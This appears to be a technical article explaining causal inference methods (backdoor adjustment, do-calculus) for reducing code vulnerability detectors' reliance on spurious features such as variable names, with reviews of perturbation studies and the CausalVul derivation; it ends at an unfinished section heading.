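# Causal debiasing of code models: do-calculus, the backdoor criterion and spurious features

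## Code models, spurious features and the idea of causal adjustment

Causal debiasing of code models is a set of techniques for making these models depend less on misleading surface features. A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts a label or produces text or code. Most of the causal work concerns vulnerability detection, the task of deciding whether a function contains a security flaw. A model trained for this task learns whatever correlates with the label in its training data, including both the flaw itself and incidental features such as one team's variable names. A model that depends on those names will do badly on code from people who name things differently.

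The techniques come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from mere correlations. Their main tool is backdoor adjustment, which averages predictions over the values of a misleading factor, weighting each value by how common it is in the whole population. (Backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, are unrelated.) Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) present one such system, CausalVul, in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, and believe it is the first in software engineering.

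### How an encoder reads a function

CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) is typical of the models involved. It is an encoder, so it turns text into vectors of numbers and does not by itself write new text. It has 125 million parameters, far fewer than current language models.

The network takes a function as a sequence of tokens (names, keywords, operators and brackets) with a special marker in front. It holds a vector for each token and for the marker, and each layer updates every vector using the tokens on both sides. Feng and colleagues use the marker's final vector as a summary of the whole sequence. A vector that stands for a piece of code in this way is called a representation. To build a classifier, one adds a small layer that turns the summary into a probability for each label, here "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable".

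Training has two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. CodeBERT was pre-trained on 2.1 million functions paired with their documentation and 6.4 million functions without any, all from public GitHub projects and written in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python or Ruby. In one pre-training task, 15% of the tokens were hidden and the model predicted them. In another, some tokens were replaced with plausible alternatives and the model identified the replacements. Neither task needs human labels. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller labelled dataset for a specific task. Vulnerability datasets are mostly in C, which was not among the pre-training languages, so the model has to learn most of what it knows about C during fine-tuning.

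CodeBERT's design does not distinguish variable names from operations that affect what the program does. It receives both `nbits` and `malloc` as tokens, and its pre-training rewards attention to names because many of the hidden tokens it must predict are names. The causal studies also repeatedly use two other encoders that still take names as input but add other information. GraphCodeBERT adds data flow between variables, and UniXcoder adds the program's syntax tree and comments.

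### Devign, Big-Vul and the F1 score

Most of the experiments use two datasets. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2019) built the first, described in *Devign*, from commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. They kept the commits whose messages contained security-related keywords, and four security researchers spent 600 working hours deciding which of these fixed a vulnerability. The dataset contains the pre-fix version of every function that a fixing commit changed, labelled vulnerable, and functions that the other commits changed, labelled non-vulnerable. Each function's label therefore comes from a judgement about the whole commit.

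The original collection covered four C projects. The commonly used part covers two: QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, and FFmpeg, a library for audio and video. Rahman and colleagues count 27,318 functions in this part and report that 53.22% are vulnerable. In the original paper, Zhou and colleagues had 22,361 functions from the same two projects after dropping very long functions and those that their tools could not process. Of these, 10,068, or 45%, were vulnerable. Both percentages could be right only if about nine in ten of the dropped functions were vulnerable, so the lower one is probably correct.

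Big-Vul is larger and much less balanced. Rahman and colleagues describe it as 188,636 functions, 5.78% of them vulnerable, collected by crawling the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures database, a public register of known flaws. Both datasets contain FFmpeg code, so anyone who trains on one and tests on the other has to leave FFmpeg out.

Researchers usually score models on these datasets by F1. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and runs from 0 to 1:

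F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Big-Vul, a program that calls every function safe is 94% accurate, but its F1 is zero because it finds no vulnerable functions. However, F1 depends heavily on how common vulnerable functions are. A program that flags every function has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the vulnerable share, so its F1 is 0.11 on Big-Vul and about 0.62 on a dataset that is 45% vulnerable. An F1 near 0.6 on Devign is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model can detect vulnerabilities. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect with their own model. Its F1 was 0.73 on the four projects combined, but fell to 0.27 when they resampled the test data so that only 10% of functions were vulnerable, even though accuracy rose from 72% to 76%.

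### Spurious and causal features

This invented C function has a memory leak:

```c
char *read_name(FILE *f) {
    char *myvar = malloc(64);
    if (myvar == NULL)
        return NULL;
    if (fgets(myvar, 64, f) == NULL)
        return NULL;      /* leak: no free() on this path */
    return myvar;
}
```

The call to `malloc` reserves memory. If reading from the file then fails, the function returns without freeing the memory, and a program that hits this path often enough will run out. This memory leak is a causal feature, a property of the code that makes the label "vulnerable" true. If functions containing the name `myvar` happen to be vulnerable more often than others in the training data, the name is a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label without making it true.

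Renaming a variable from `myvar` to `buffer` doesn't change what a program does. Such an edit is called a semantics-preserving perturbation, and a vulnerability detector that relies on the flaw itself should give the same answer before and after it. Rahman and colleagues show that CodeBERT gave a function called `av_fft_init` a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable, but only 0.23 after they renamed three variables. They describe the flaw as a memory leak caused by misusing the call that frees memory. That leak is hard to find in the code they print, which frees the memory if initialisation fails and otherwise passes it to the caller, so the label may depend on something outside the function. Even if it does, the drop in probability is a problem, because the two versions do the same thing.

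Ordinary training does not favour causal features over spurious ones. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error on the training data, and a spurious feature reduces that error just as well while the correlation lasts. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of sea turtles and tortoises. Most of the sea turtles have blue water behind them, so a model can sort the pictures by background colour, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. Benchmark scores do not reveal this shortcut if the test pictures have the same backgrounds, but it shows up when the model is given pictures from elsewhere.

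### Confounders, and the difference between seeing and doing

When a harmless name correlates with vulnerability, the usual explanation is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the label and so creates a correlation that is not an effect of the input. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, junior developers may like the name `myvar` and may also write more vulnerable code. Functions that contain `myvar` will then be vulnerable more often, even though the name doesn't cause the vulnerability.

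A causal graph puts such a story into arrows. An arrow from A to B says that A directly influences B, and a missing arrow says that it does not. Here the graph is

name ← seniority → vulnerability

with no arrow from the name to the vulnerability. The graph is an assumption about how the data came to be. People draw it from what they know or believe, and the dataset cannot supply it.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, use ice cream to explain what the graph is for. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather raises both. Days with low sales have less crime, since they are mostly cold, but closing all the ice cream shops would lower sales without changing crime. The notation distinguishes selecting cases from intervening in them. P(Y | X=x) is the probability of Y among the cases where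 X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X=x)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x in every case.

Setting a variable X from outside is an intervention. In the graph, it cuts every arrow into X, because X's causes no longer determine its value, and leaves the other arrows unchanged. If a company ordered every developer to use the name `myvar`, the arrow from seniority to the name would disappear, and so would the correlation between the name and the flaws.

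### The backdoor criterion and the adjustment formula

Often nobody can carry out the intervention, and the question becomes whether ordinary records can stand in for it. The backdoor criterion is a test of whether a given set of variables is enough to remove the confounding. A path in a causal graph is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Paths that enter X through an arrow are backdoor paths, and in the words of Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, they "carry spurious associations". A set of variables Z passes the test if two conditions hold:

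1. No variable in Z is a descendant of X, that is, something that X influences directly or through other variables.
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that enters X through an arrow.

A set of variables that researchers average over in this way is called an adjustment set. The first condition excludes descendants of X because X may affect Y through them, and holding them fixed would then hide part of the effect being measured.

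Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases with the same value of that variable. Conditioning on seniority blocks the path from name to vulnerability, because seniority does not vary among junior developers alone and so cannot produce a correlation. Conditioning on a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, instead opens a path that was closed. Suppose reviewers select functions that have odd names or contain a flaw. Even if names and flaws are unrelated in the codebase as a whole, they are correlated among the selected functions, because any of these with an ordinary name must contain a flaw. Pearl therefore warns against adjusting for as many variables as possible, since some of them increase the bias.

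When Z satisfies both conditions, the effect of X on Y follows from the backdoor formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

It helps to set this beside the ordinary conditional probability, which one can split up in nearly the same way:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The ordinary and adjusted versions differ only in their weights. The ordinary version weights each value of z by how common it is among the cases with X = x, so functions containing `myvar` count mostly as junior work. The adjusted version weights it by how common it is in the whole population. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell justify this change on the grounds that intervening on X, which cuts the arrows into it, changes neither the distribution of Z nor the way Y responds to X and Z together.

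The right-hand side of the backdoor formula contains no do(), so it can be computed from data on X, Y and Z. A causal quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from observational data alone, under stated assumptions. The backdoor criterion is one way to show that a quantity is identifiable. Pearl's do-calculus is more general. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do() until, where possible, only observable probabilities remain.

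### A worked example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, a company has 1,000 functions, half written by junior developers and half by senior developers. The name `myvar` appears in 80% of the junior functions and in 20% of the senior ones. Junior functions are vulnerable 30% of the time and senior functions 10% of the time, whatever names they contain.

| Written by | With `myvar` | Vulnerable among these | Without `myvar` | Vulnerable among these |
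|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior developers | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| Senior developers | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 130 (26%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

Functions with `myvar` are vulnerable nearly twice as often as functions without it. The adjustment weights the vulnerability rate within each group of developers by that group's share of all functions. With `myvar`, this gives 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%. The result is the same without `myvar` because the rate within each group does not depend on the name, so the adjustment removes the name's apparent effect.

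The raw figures are still correct within this company. A function with `myvar` has a 26% chance of being vulnerable there, and a model that has learned this will predict better than one that ignores names. At a second company where the naming habits are reversed and senior developers favour `myvar`, functions with the name are vulnerable only 14% of the time, so the learned rule wrongly treats the name as a sign of higher risk. The adjusted 20% is right on average at both companies, as long as junior developers write half of the functions at each. Adjustment should therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on familiar data and improve it on unfamiliar data.

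Adjustment can also reverse a comparison. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a drug example with 700 patients, in which men recover more often than women and most men do not take the drug. The raw recovery rates implied by their figures are 78% with the drug and 83% without it. Weighting the separate rates for men and women by each sex's share of all 700 patients gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

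### What the formula needs from the data

The formula requires a probability for every combination of x and z, so it can fail without overlap. Overlap, also called positivity, means that every value of the adjustment set can occur together with every value of the input. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025), a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, distinguishes two ways this requirement can fail. A combination may be possible but by chance rare or absent in the data, as when none of the senior developers in the sample happened to write `myvar`. Or it may be impossible, as when a style checker rejects the name in every repository that senior developers work on. In the second case, more data will not help, and the effect for that group is undefined.

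In a table of counts, a combination that never occurs in the data shows up as an empty cell. A neural network will output a probability for such a combination with no sign that it was missing from the training data, and the average will include that probability.

The formula also requires measurements of Z. Rahman and colleagues treat a developer's expertise and style as hidden variables that the training data do not record. Adjustment may still be possible when a confounder is hidden, if a measured variable blocks the same path. In one of the graphs that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss, a study failed to record patients' socioeconomic status, which affects both their weight and their choice of treatment. Adjusting for weight is enough there because, apart from its effect on treatment, status affects recovery only through weight. Without such a substitute, the backdoor criterion cannot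 identify the effect. In the worked example, X was a name and Z was a fact about the author, but a code classifier's input is the whole function, including its names, so deciding what to average over requires further argument.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether causal adjustment helps real code models. Perturbation tests rename variables or add code that never runs, and check whether the predictions change. Renaming a variable is itself an intervention, so these tests are the most direct check on whether a model uses names. Theoretical analysis is needed to establish what the adjustment formula means, and what it assumes, when a network supplies the probabilities. Retraining experiments compare a model that has the causal step with a baseline, which is the same model trained in the usual way. Out-of-distribution tests use data from a different source than the training data, such as other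 software projects, where the spurious features learned in training should no longer help.

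## Perturbation tests: which surface features mislead code models

Rahman and colleagues changed CodeBERT's prediction for `av_fft_init` by renaming `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, which they took from names typical of non-vulnerable training functions. In a two-dimensional plot of CodeBERT's representations, the original function appears among the vulnerable functions and the renamed one among the non-vulnerable ones. Because one function is little evidence about a whole model, they then altered every function in the Devign and Big-Vul test sets.

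They call a feature spurious when a change to it meets three conditions:

1. The change does not alter what the function does.
2. The model's prediction changes.
3. The replacement names or calls come from the training data.

The third condition excludes made-up strings, because a model could make errors on a name absent from its training data without having learned any correlation. For the second condition, Rahman and colleagues measure F1 over the whole test set instead of counting changed predictions. This check is less strict, because F1 can stay the same if a renaming corrects as many errors as it introduces.

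The first condition is easy to meet for local variable names and harder for larger edits. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tests whether language models' reasoning about vulnerabilities survives 26 kinds of semantics-preserving edit. It uses only small, self-contained programs from the Juliet test suite, because automated edits to real vulnerabilities that span several functions could accidentally alter the flaw. Two of its authors also marked the lines that cause each flaw so that the edits would not change them.

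### Three ways to mislead a detector

Rahman and colleagues first renamed variables at random with an existing refactoring tool, and F1 hardly moved. They then designed three targeted perturbations.

PerturbVar changes variable names. It ranks them by how often they occur in vulnerable and in non-vulnerable training functions. It then gives each vulnerable test function names drawn from the K most frequent non-vulnerable ones, excluding any that also occur in vulnerable training functions. Non-vulnerable test functions get names chosen the opposite way. K ranged from 100 down to 5.

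PerturbAPI leaves the names unchanged and inserts API calls (calls to functions that a library or another part of the system provides) that are common in the opposite class. A condition that is never true keeps these calls from running, which makes them dead code. PerturbJoint combines the two perturbations.

The table gives F1 for each model, with the lowest score over all values of K where names changed.

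| Test set | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Devign | UniXcoder, Big-Vul | GraphCodeBERT, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Random renaming | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| PerturbVar, worst K | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Random dead code | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
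| PerturbAPI | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| PerturbJoint, worst K | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Random renaming makes these models appear to barely use names, because a random name usually carries little information about the label and so shifts the prediction in no particular direction. The names in PerturbVar all shift the prediction towards the wrong answer. A test for reliance on names therefore has to identify which names go with which label in the training data, and then put them in functions with the other label.

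PerturbVar is also close to a worst case, because it uses the true label of every test function to pick misleading names. Developers on a new project choose names without knowing which ones were common in the vulnerable functions a model was trained on. Performance in ordinary use probably lies between the random and targeted scores.

Rahman and colleagues also report that more frequent names reduce performance more. On Devign, this holds for CodeBERT, whose F1 is 0.61 with names from the top 100 and 0.52 with names from the top 5, but not for UniXcoder, which scores 0.52 with either set.

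Much milder renaming, with names not chosen to mislead, can also make models that write code fail. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) tested three models that repair vulnerabilities by generating a patch. It took ten cases that the models had patched correctly, renamed the local variables consistently and checked the new patches by hand. The models failed in 40% to 70% of cases. In one case, changing `plenbytes` to `nbytes` was enough to make a model omit a necessary check on a return value and write an irrelevant function call instead. The sample is small, and the score could only go down because the models had originally patched every case correctly.

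### Calls in code that never runs

PerturbAPI reduced performance more than renaming did in five of the six columns and by the same amount in the sixth. On Big-Vul, it lowered all three models' F1 to about 0.1, roughly what a program would score by flagging every function.

It is less clear that a spurious feature explains the PerturbAPI results. The calls a function makes, unlike its variable names, often do make it vulnerable. In `av_fft_init`, Rahman and colleagues identify the calls that allocate and free memory as the causal features. The inserted calls are harmless only because they never run. A model that didn't detect this would misclassify the function even if it had learned exactly which calls are dangerous in live code. PerturbAPI may therefore measure a failure to recognise dead code as much as a reliance on misleading names.

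A model might also react to large blocks of dead code simply because they are unusual. The random dead code controls for this, and it lowered the three models' scores by at most 0.02. However, Rahman and colleagues do not give its length, so it may not match PerturbAPI, which inserts blocks of five calls at five places in each function. An encoder reads only a limited number of tokens, so a long insertion could also push part of the original function out of the input.

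F1 also doesn't show whether a model's errors were false alarms or missed vulnerabilities. Rahman and colleagues describe models that confuse the classes in both directions. But a program that flagged 15% of functions at random would also score about 0.22 on Devign, the same as UniXcoder under PerturbJoint, so UniXcoder may instead have started labeling most functions safe. Separate figures for precision and recall would show whether it did.

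Two edits that each mislead a model can partly cancel out when combined, at least as measured by F1. GraphCodeBERT's F1 on Devign is 0.47 with the API-call edit alone. When Rahman and colleagues also renamed variables, using names from the top 100, it rose to 0.59. It fell below 0.47 only at K = 10.

### Removing the flaw and leaving the rest

All of these tests reward a model for keeping its prediction after an edit, so a detector that flags every function would get a perfect score. To test whether a detector responds to the flaw, researchers also have to remove the flaw and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

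Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested flaw detectors with edits that keep a flaw and edits that remove it. They trained five detectors on SARD, a public collection of 22,080 C and C++ files whose comments mark where each flaw is and how to fix it. They wrote rules to find ten kinds of flaw and edit them automatically. In one example, a program reserves 10 bytes of memory and copies in ten integers, which need more than 10 bytes. A feature-preserving perturbation reserves one byte fewer or copies one byte more, so the overflow remains. A feature-eliminating perturbation enlarges the memory to fit the copy, or shrinks the copy to fit the memory. A good detector should keep its prediction after the first kind of edit and change it after the second.

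On average, only about 2% of the feature-preserving edits changed a prediction, but this is weak evidence of robustness because about 84% of the feature-eliminating edits also left the prediction at "vulnerable", although they removed the flaw. LineVul, a detector built on the same kind of encoder as CodeBERT, never changed its prediction after either kind of edit. SySeVR, which also works on tokens, had the highest rate of changed predictions after repairs of double frees, where a program frees the same memory twice. It changed its prediction after 92% of these repairs, but also after 36% of the edits that left the flaw in.

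The 84% is strong evidence that these detectors were not using the flaw, though it does not show what they used instead. They may have memorised their training data. Das and colleagues edited functions from the dataset on which they had trained the detectors, and an edit can be as small as one number. A model that had memorised a function might well give the edited version the same label. Das and colleagues also say that LineVul severely overfits to SARD. They checked the edits by hand in 363 of the 6,525 relevant files, so faulty repairs are unlikely to explain much of the result.

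They also tested spurious features directly. Changing the indentation made almost no difference to the two token-based detectors. Replacing names with neutral symbols lowered LineVul's precision by 68% and left its recall almost unchanged, so LineVul must have flagged many more harmless functions. Random renaming had a far smaller effect on CodeBERT. But these neutral symbols need not occur in the training data, so the test does not meet Rahman and colleagues' third condition, and some of the lost precision may be due to the symbols being unfamiliar.

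Das and colleagues tested three detectors that represent code as a graph by inserting either a line that prints nothing or the line `if(0==1) return;`, which has no effect because zero never equals one. The `if` line reduced recall by 29% for DeepWukong and by 21% for ReVeal. It had practically no effect on DeepDFA, which uses only how data flows between variables.

Das and colleagues trace this effect to the dataset. In 326 SARD files, the official fix for a flaw puts the dangerous call behind a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`. A detector trained on these files can learn that impossible conditions mean "fixed". The origin of this spurious feature is unusually clear. PerturbAPI also hides its calls behind an impossible condition, which is another reason for caution about it. These fixes are probably not the whole explanation, though, because Das and colleagues found a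 similar effect when they tested ReVeal on QEMU and FFmpeg, where programmers have little reason to fix bugs this way.

*VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) also tested a detector on pairs of near-identical functions with opposite labels. The detector is a graph network modelled on the one in the Devign paper, and they studied only one kind of flaw, the use of outside input without proper checks. Their source data had 14,473 safe functions and 471 vulnerable ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to edit each function slightly to reverse its label, and kept 13,778 pairs after discarding the failures.

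The network trained only on the original functions classified 51.8% of a balanced test set correctly. It judged both members correctly in 4.5% of pairs and called both safe in 95.4%. When Egea and colleagues grouped the test functions by label and similarity of representation, accuracy in the worst group was below 2%. For one vulnerable function, they measured how hiding one part of the code changed the importance of the others. The network's prediction seemed to depend heavily on `EPERM`, a standard error code that does not make the function vulnerable.

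Egea and colleagues attribute these failures to spurious correlations, but a shortage of examples could cause most of them. After filtering, they had 429 real vulnerable functions, which they repeated in training to balance the classes. A network trained on so few may label nearly every new function safe. If it does, any group of vulnerable functions will score close to zero, so the worst-group figure adds little evidence of spurious correlations. The `EPERM` finding is more specific, but it concerns only one function.

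Adding the edited functions to the training data raised accuracy to as much as 97.8%. But the test set may also contain a shortcut. In the full set of pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote 97% of the vulnerable functions, and 97% of the safe ones are originals. If the test set has the same mix, a network could be right about 97% of the time just by recognising GPT-4o-mini's edits. Egea and colleagues repeated some training examples to balance both the labels and the sources, which makes this shortcut less useful to learn, but the test cannot rule out that the network learned it anyway.

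### Sensitivity, confounding and doCode

A changed prediction proves that a model is sensitive to a feature, but not that a confounder, such as the developer's seniority, produced the correlation in the data. Among the thousands of names in a training set, some will occur in only one class by chance. PerturbVar looks for exactly these names, so the correlation the model learned may be a coincidence. The tests would give the same result whether the correlation came from a confounder or from chance, so they are a good reason to want a correction but do not establish that backdoor adjustment is the right one.

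A tester can change names alone, but other properties of code are hard to change in isolation. For example, buggy and fixed versions of a method may differ in length as well as correctness, and length may also affect a model's predictions.

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) address this in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* with doCode, a method that uses the backdoor formula to analyse a trained model without retraining it. X is a property of the code, such as whether it contains a bug, and Y is how well the model predicts the code. Z is a set of measurements that may influence both, such as the number of lines, loops or subwords (the pieces into which the model splits words). The formula adjusts for Z to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the average difference in Y that a change in X would make. Palacio and colleagues then check the estimate,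 for example by replacing X with random values, which should bring the effect to zero.

Palacio and colleagues applied this mainly to models that predict the next token of Java code. In one test, they used 64,722 buggy and fixed methods and measured performance by cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives the actual tokens a low probability. For a version of GPT-2, the distributions of cross-entropy on buggy and fixed code were 0.67 apart on a scale where 0 means identical, but the estimated effect of bugs after adjustment was −0.0002. They conclude that confounding explains the association, and point to the number of subwords, whose correlation with cross-entropy was 0.88.

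The adjusted effect is tiny, but its contrast with 0.67 is weaker evidence of confounding than it seems. The 0.67 measures how well one can tell two distributions apart, while the adjusted effect is a difference in average cross-entropy. Two narrow distributions can be easy to tell apart even when their averages barely differ. A fair comparison would be between the unadjusted and adjusted differences in averages.

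In another test, Palacio and colleagues used a version of CodeBERT trained to fill in hidden tokens. They took 8,299 pieces of Python code and hid either the tokens of one syntactic element, such as an `if` statement, or the same number of random tokens. They report that hiding random tokens damaged the predicted code more, and infer that CodeBERT does not entirely capture program structure. One could also argue the opposite, since a model that has learned the syntax should restore syntactic elements more easily than random tokens.

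The test closest to renaming used 666 methods from pairs of Type II clones, pieces of code that differ only in names, literal values, types, comments and layout. Palacio and colleagues asked whether a larger textual difference between two clones leads to a larger difference in cross-entropy. With backdoor adjustment, the estimated effects for three models were large (0.56, 0.63 and 0.87). They concluded that these differences influence the models' predictions.

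They also estimated the same effects with an instrumental variable, which is a variable that influences X and can affect Y only through X. With the number of subwords as the instrument, the estimates fell to between 0.0008 and 0.0018, several hundred times smaller than the backdoor estimates. This instrument is hard to defend because, in the test on buggy code, Palacio and colleagues treat the number of subwords as a confounder that affects cross-entropy directly. The backdoor estimates are also uncertain. They roughly halved when Palacio and colleagues simulated an unobserved confounder, and there were too few data to run the check with random values. The two methods give different estimates for the same models and clones because each assumes a different causal role for the number of subwords.

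## How do-calculus and the backdoor criterion give a formula for a classifier

The backdoor formula requires measurements of a confounder, or of something that blocks the same path, but a classifier's training data usually contain only inputs and labels. CausalVul addresses this with an approach from image recognition. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* that inputs and labels alone do not determine the causal effect of an image on its label. They then added three assumptions under which a neural network can estimate that effect, and tested the resulting formula on images.

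### A causal graph for labelled images

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in its training photographs are in front of water. In Mao and colleagues' graph, X is the image, Y is its label, and U_XY and U_X are unobserved variables. The "concept vector" U_XY stands for everything that affects both the image and the label, such as the wings and flippers that appear in the image and make an annotator think of a waterbird. U_X stands for nuisances such as the background, which affect only the image.

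An arrow also runs from X to Y, because a person chooses the label by looking at the picture. Liu and colleagues draw the arrow in the same direction for the same reason.

The last variable, S, is a switch between domains. A domain is one source of data, such as a particular collection of photographs. The full graph is

U_X → X, U_XY → X, U_XY → Y, X → Y, S → X

S points only at X, so the process that generates pictures may differ between the training domain and a new one, but the labelling process and the distribution of concepts must stay the same.

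### What carries over to a new domain

Mao and colleagues prove three propositions about this graph. In their notation, P is a probability in the training domain and P* is the corresponding probability in the new domain.

The ordinary conditional probability of a label given an image can differ between domains, so P*(Y | X) may not equal P(Y | X). The image is a collider, with arrows coming in from both S and U_XY, so conditioning on it opens the path S → X ← U_XY → Y. The label can then depend on the domain even given the image, though two domains might still happen to have the same conditional probability.

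The causal effect does carry over between domains, that is, P*(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | do(X)). Intervening to set the image X removes every arrow into it, including the one from S. The effect then depends only on the labelling process and the distribution of concepts, which are the same in both domains by assumption.

This equality would fail if the concepts also changed. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives the example of a trial in Los Angeles that measures an effect separately for each age group. To apply the results to New York, where people are older on average, one has to weight them by New York's age distribution. Likewise, the adjusted 20% for the variable name `myvar` would become 16% at a company where junior developers wrote only 30% of the functions.

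A stable quantity is also not necessarily the best predictor, because raw correlations predict better wherever they still hold. Mao and colleagues propose P(Y | do(X)) as a surrogate for P*(Y | X), which nobody can estimate without labelled data from the new domain. The propositions do not prove that the surrogate will be more accurate there.

The remaining proposition is that P(Y | do(X)) is not identifiable from images and labels alone. Pearl calls a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observational data must also agree on that quantity. Suppose the company in the worked example had kept no record of who wrote each function. It would know only that 130 of 500 functions with `myvar` were vulnerable, against 70 of 500 without it. These counts are consistent with two explanations. Seniority might explain the whole difference, in which case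 ordering everyone to use the name would give a vulnerability rate of 20%. Or the name itself might do harm, for instance by clashing with a global variable, and the same order would give 26%.

Without more assumptions, the data can only limit the effect to a range. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, use a bound that goes back to Pearl:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

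For `myvar`, this gives a range from 13% to 63%. For a whole photograph or function, the range is from about 0% to about 100%, because any particular one is so rare that P(x) is close to zero.

### The three added assumptions

Mao and colleagues use two networks. One turns an image x into a representation r, and the other predicts a label from a representation and an image together. A hat, as in P̂, marks a probability that a network supplies. They assume the following:

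1. Decomposition: every image consists of causal factors z and spurious factors w, which follow the graph below.
2. Sufficient representation: r keeps all of z, so images with different causal factors never get the same representation.
3. Selective prediction: given the representation r of one image and a second image x', the network takes z from r and the spurious factors w' from x'. Its output P̂(y | r, x') then equals the true P(y | z, w').

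The graph for the decomposition, with U for the hidden concepts, is

W → Z → Y, U → W, U → Y

Here Z is the cause of interest and W is the adjustment set, whereas Z was the adjustment set in the earlier backdoor formula.

Mao and colleagues use W for all the low-level signals in the picture, such as patches of blue or the texture of feathers, and not only for the background. Z is what those signals form together, such as the shape of a waterbird, and the annotator labels the picture by Z. W therefore affects the label only through Z, and any other correlation between W and the label comes from U.

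They acknowledge that this decomposition may not hold everywhere, but believe that it approximates many practical image settings. The decomposition also doesn't provide a way to compute z and w. Mao, Cha and colleagues had earlier called separating the two "still an open challenge", and the new method relies on the prediction network to separate them internally, without an explicit separation step. It is also an open question whether source code can be decomposed this way.

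### The proof, line by line

The derivation has six steps:

```text
P(y | do(x))
  = P(y | do(z, w))                          decomposition
  = P(y | do(z))                             Rule 3 of do-calculus
  = Σ_w' P(y | z, w') P(w')                  backdoor criterion
  = Σ_z',w' P(y | z, w') P(z', w')           marginalisation
  = Σ_x' P̂(y | r, x') P(x')                  sufficient representation

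and selective prediction
  = Σ_r P̂(r | x) Σ_x' P̂(y | r, x') P(x')     average over r
```

The first line only rewrites the image as its two parts. Setting x means setting both z and w.

The next line removes w from the intervention. In do-calculus, Rule 1 allows one to add or drop an observation, Rule 2 to exchange an intervention for an observation, and Rule 3 to add or drop an intervention, each under a condition on the graph. In the letters used here, the version of Rule 3 that the proof needs is

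P(y | do(z), do(w)) = P(y | do(z))

if Y and W are independent given Z in the graph without any arrows into Z or W. Deleting those arrows removes both W → Z and U → W, which leaves W connected to nothing, so the condition holds. Once somebody has fixed the shape of the bird, changing the patches of colour has no further effect on the label.

The proof then has to express do(z) in terms of observable quantities. The only backdoor path from Z to Y is Z ← W ← U → Y. Conditioning on W blocks this path, and W is not a descendant of Z, so W satisfies the backdoor criterion. The confounder U is unobserved, so the proof adjusts for W, just as the earlier medical example adjusted for body weight. The prime on w' indicates that the average runs over spurious factors from the whole population rather than using those of the image being classified.

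Marginalisation adds a sum over z', the causal factors of the other images. These factors do not appear in P(y | z, w'), so the sum leaves the value unchanged. The sum is there so that each term refers to a complete image x' = (z', w'), since a dataset contains only complete images.

The last two lines bring in the networks. A sufficient representation r stands in for z, and selective prediction allows x' to stand in for w'. Because the result holds for every r that the first network might produce from x, one can also average over several of them. The final formula is

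P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P̂(r | x) Σ_x' P̂(y | r, x') P(x')

To classify an image, the model computes its representation, combines that representation with each of many other images, and averages the predictions. The spurious factors then come from the whole training set, so the image's own background should no longer affect the result.

One line of this derivation uses do-calculus to remove w from the intervention. The backdoor line also follows from Rules 2 and 3, but Mao and colleagues could have justified it with the older backdoor criterion alone. The result depends mostly on the assumptions. Pearl reports that other researchers have proved do-calculus complete, which means that if no sequence of its rules removes every do(), the effect is not identifiable. Therefore, no other derivation could have produced the formula from the original graph.

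Mao and colleagues note in a footnote that their derivation resembles the front-door criterion. That criterion applies when X affects Y only through a measured variable, called a mediator, and the hidden confounder acts on X and Y but not on the mediator. One can then estimate how X changes the mediator and how the mediator changes Y, and combine the two estimates without measuring the confounder. In their formula, r resembles the mediator, but they say it is not exactly one because it acts as a proxy for both X and Z.

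In *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2022) start from the front-door criterion and reach a formula of the same form. They assume that the semantic content of an image is a mediator, and they also average predictions over other images x'. Because both sets of causal assumptions lead to the same form of computation, neither the formula nor good test results would show which set is right.

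### Getting one network to use two inputs selectively

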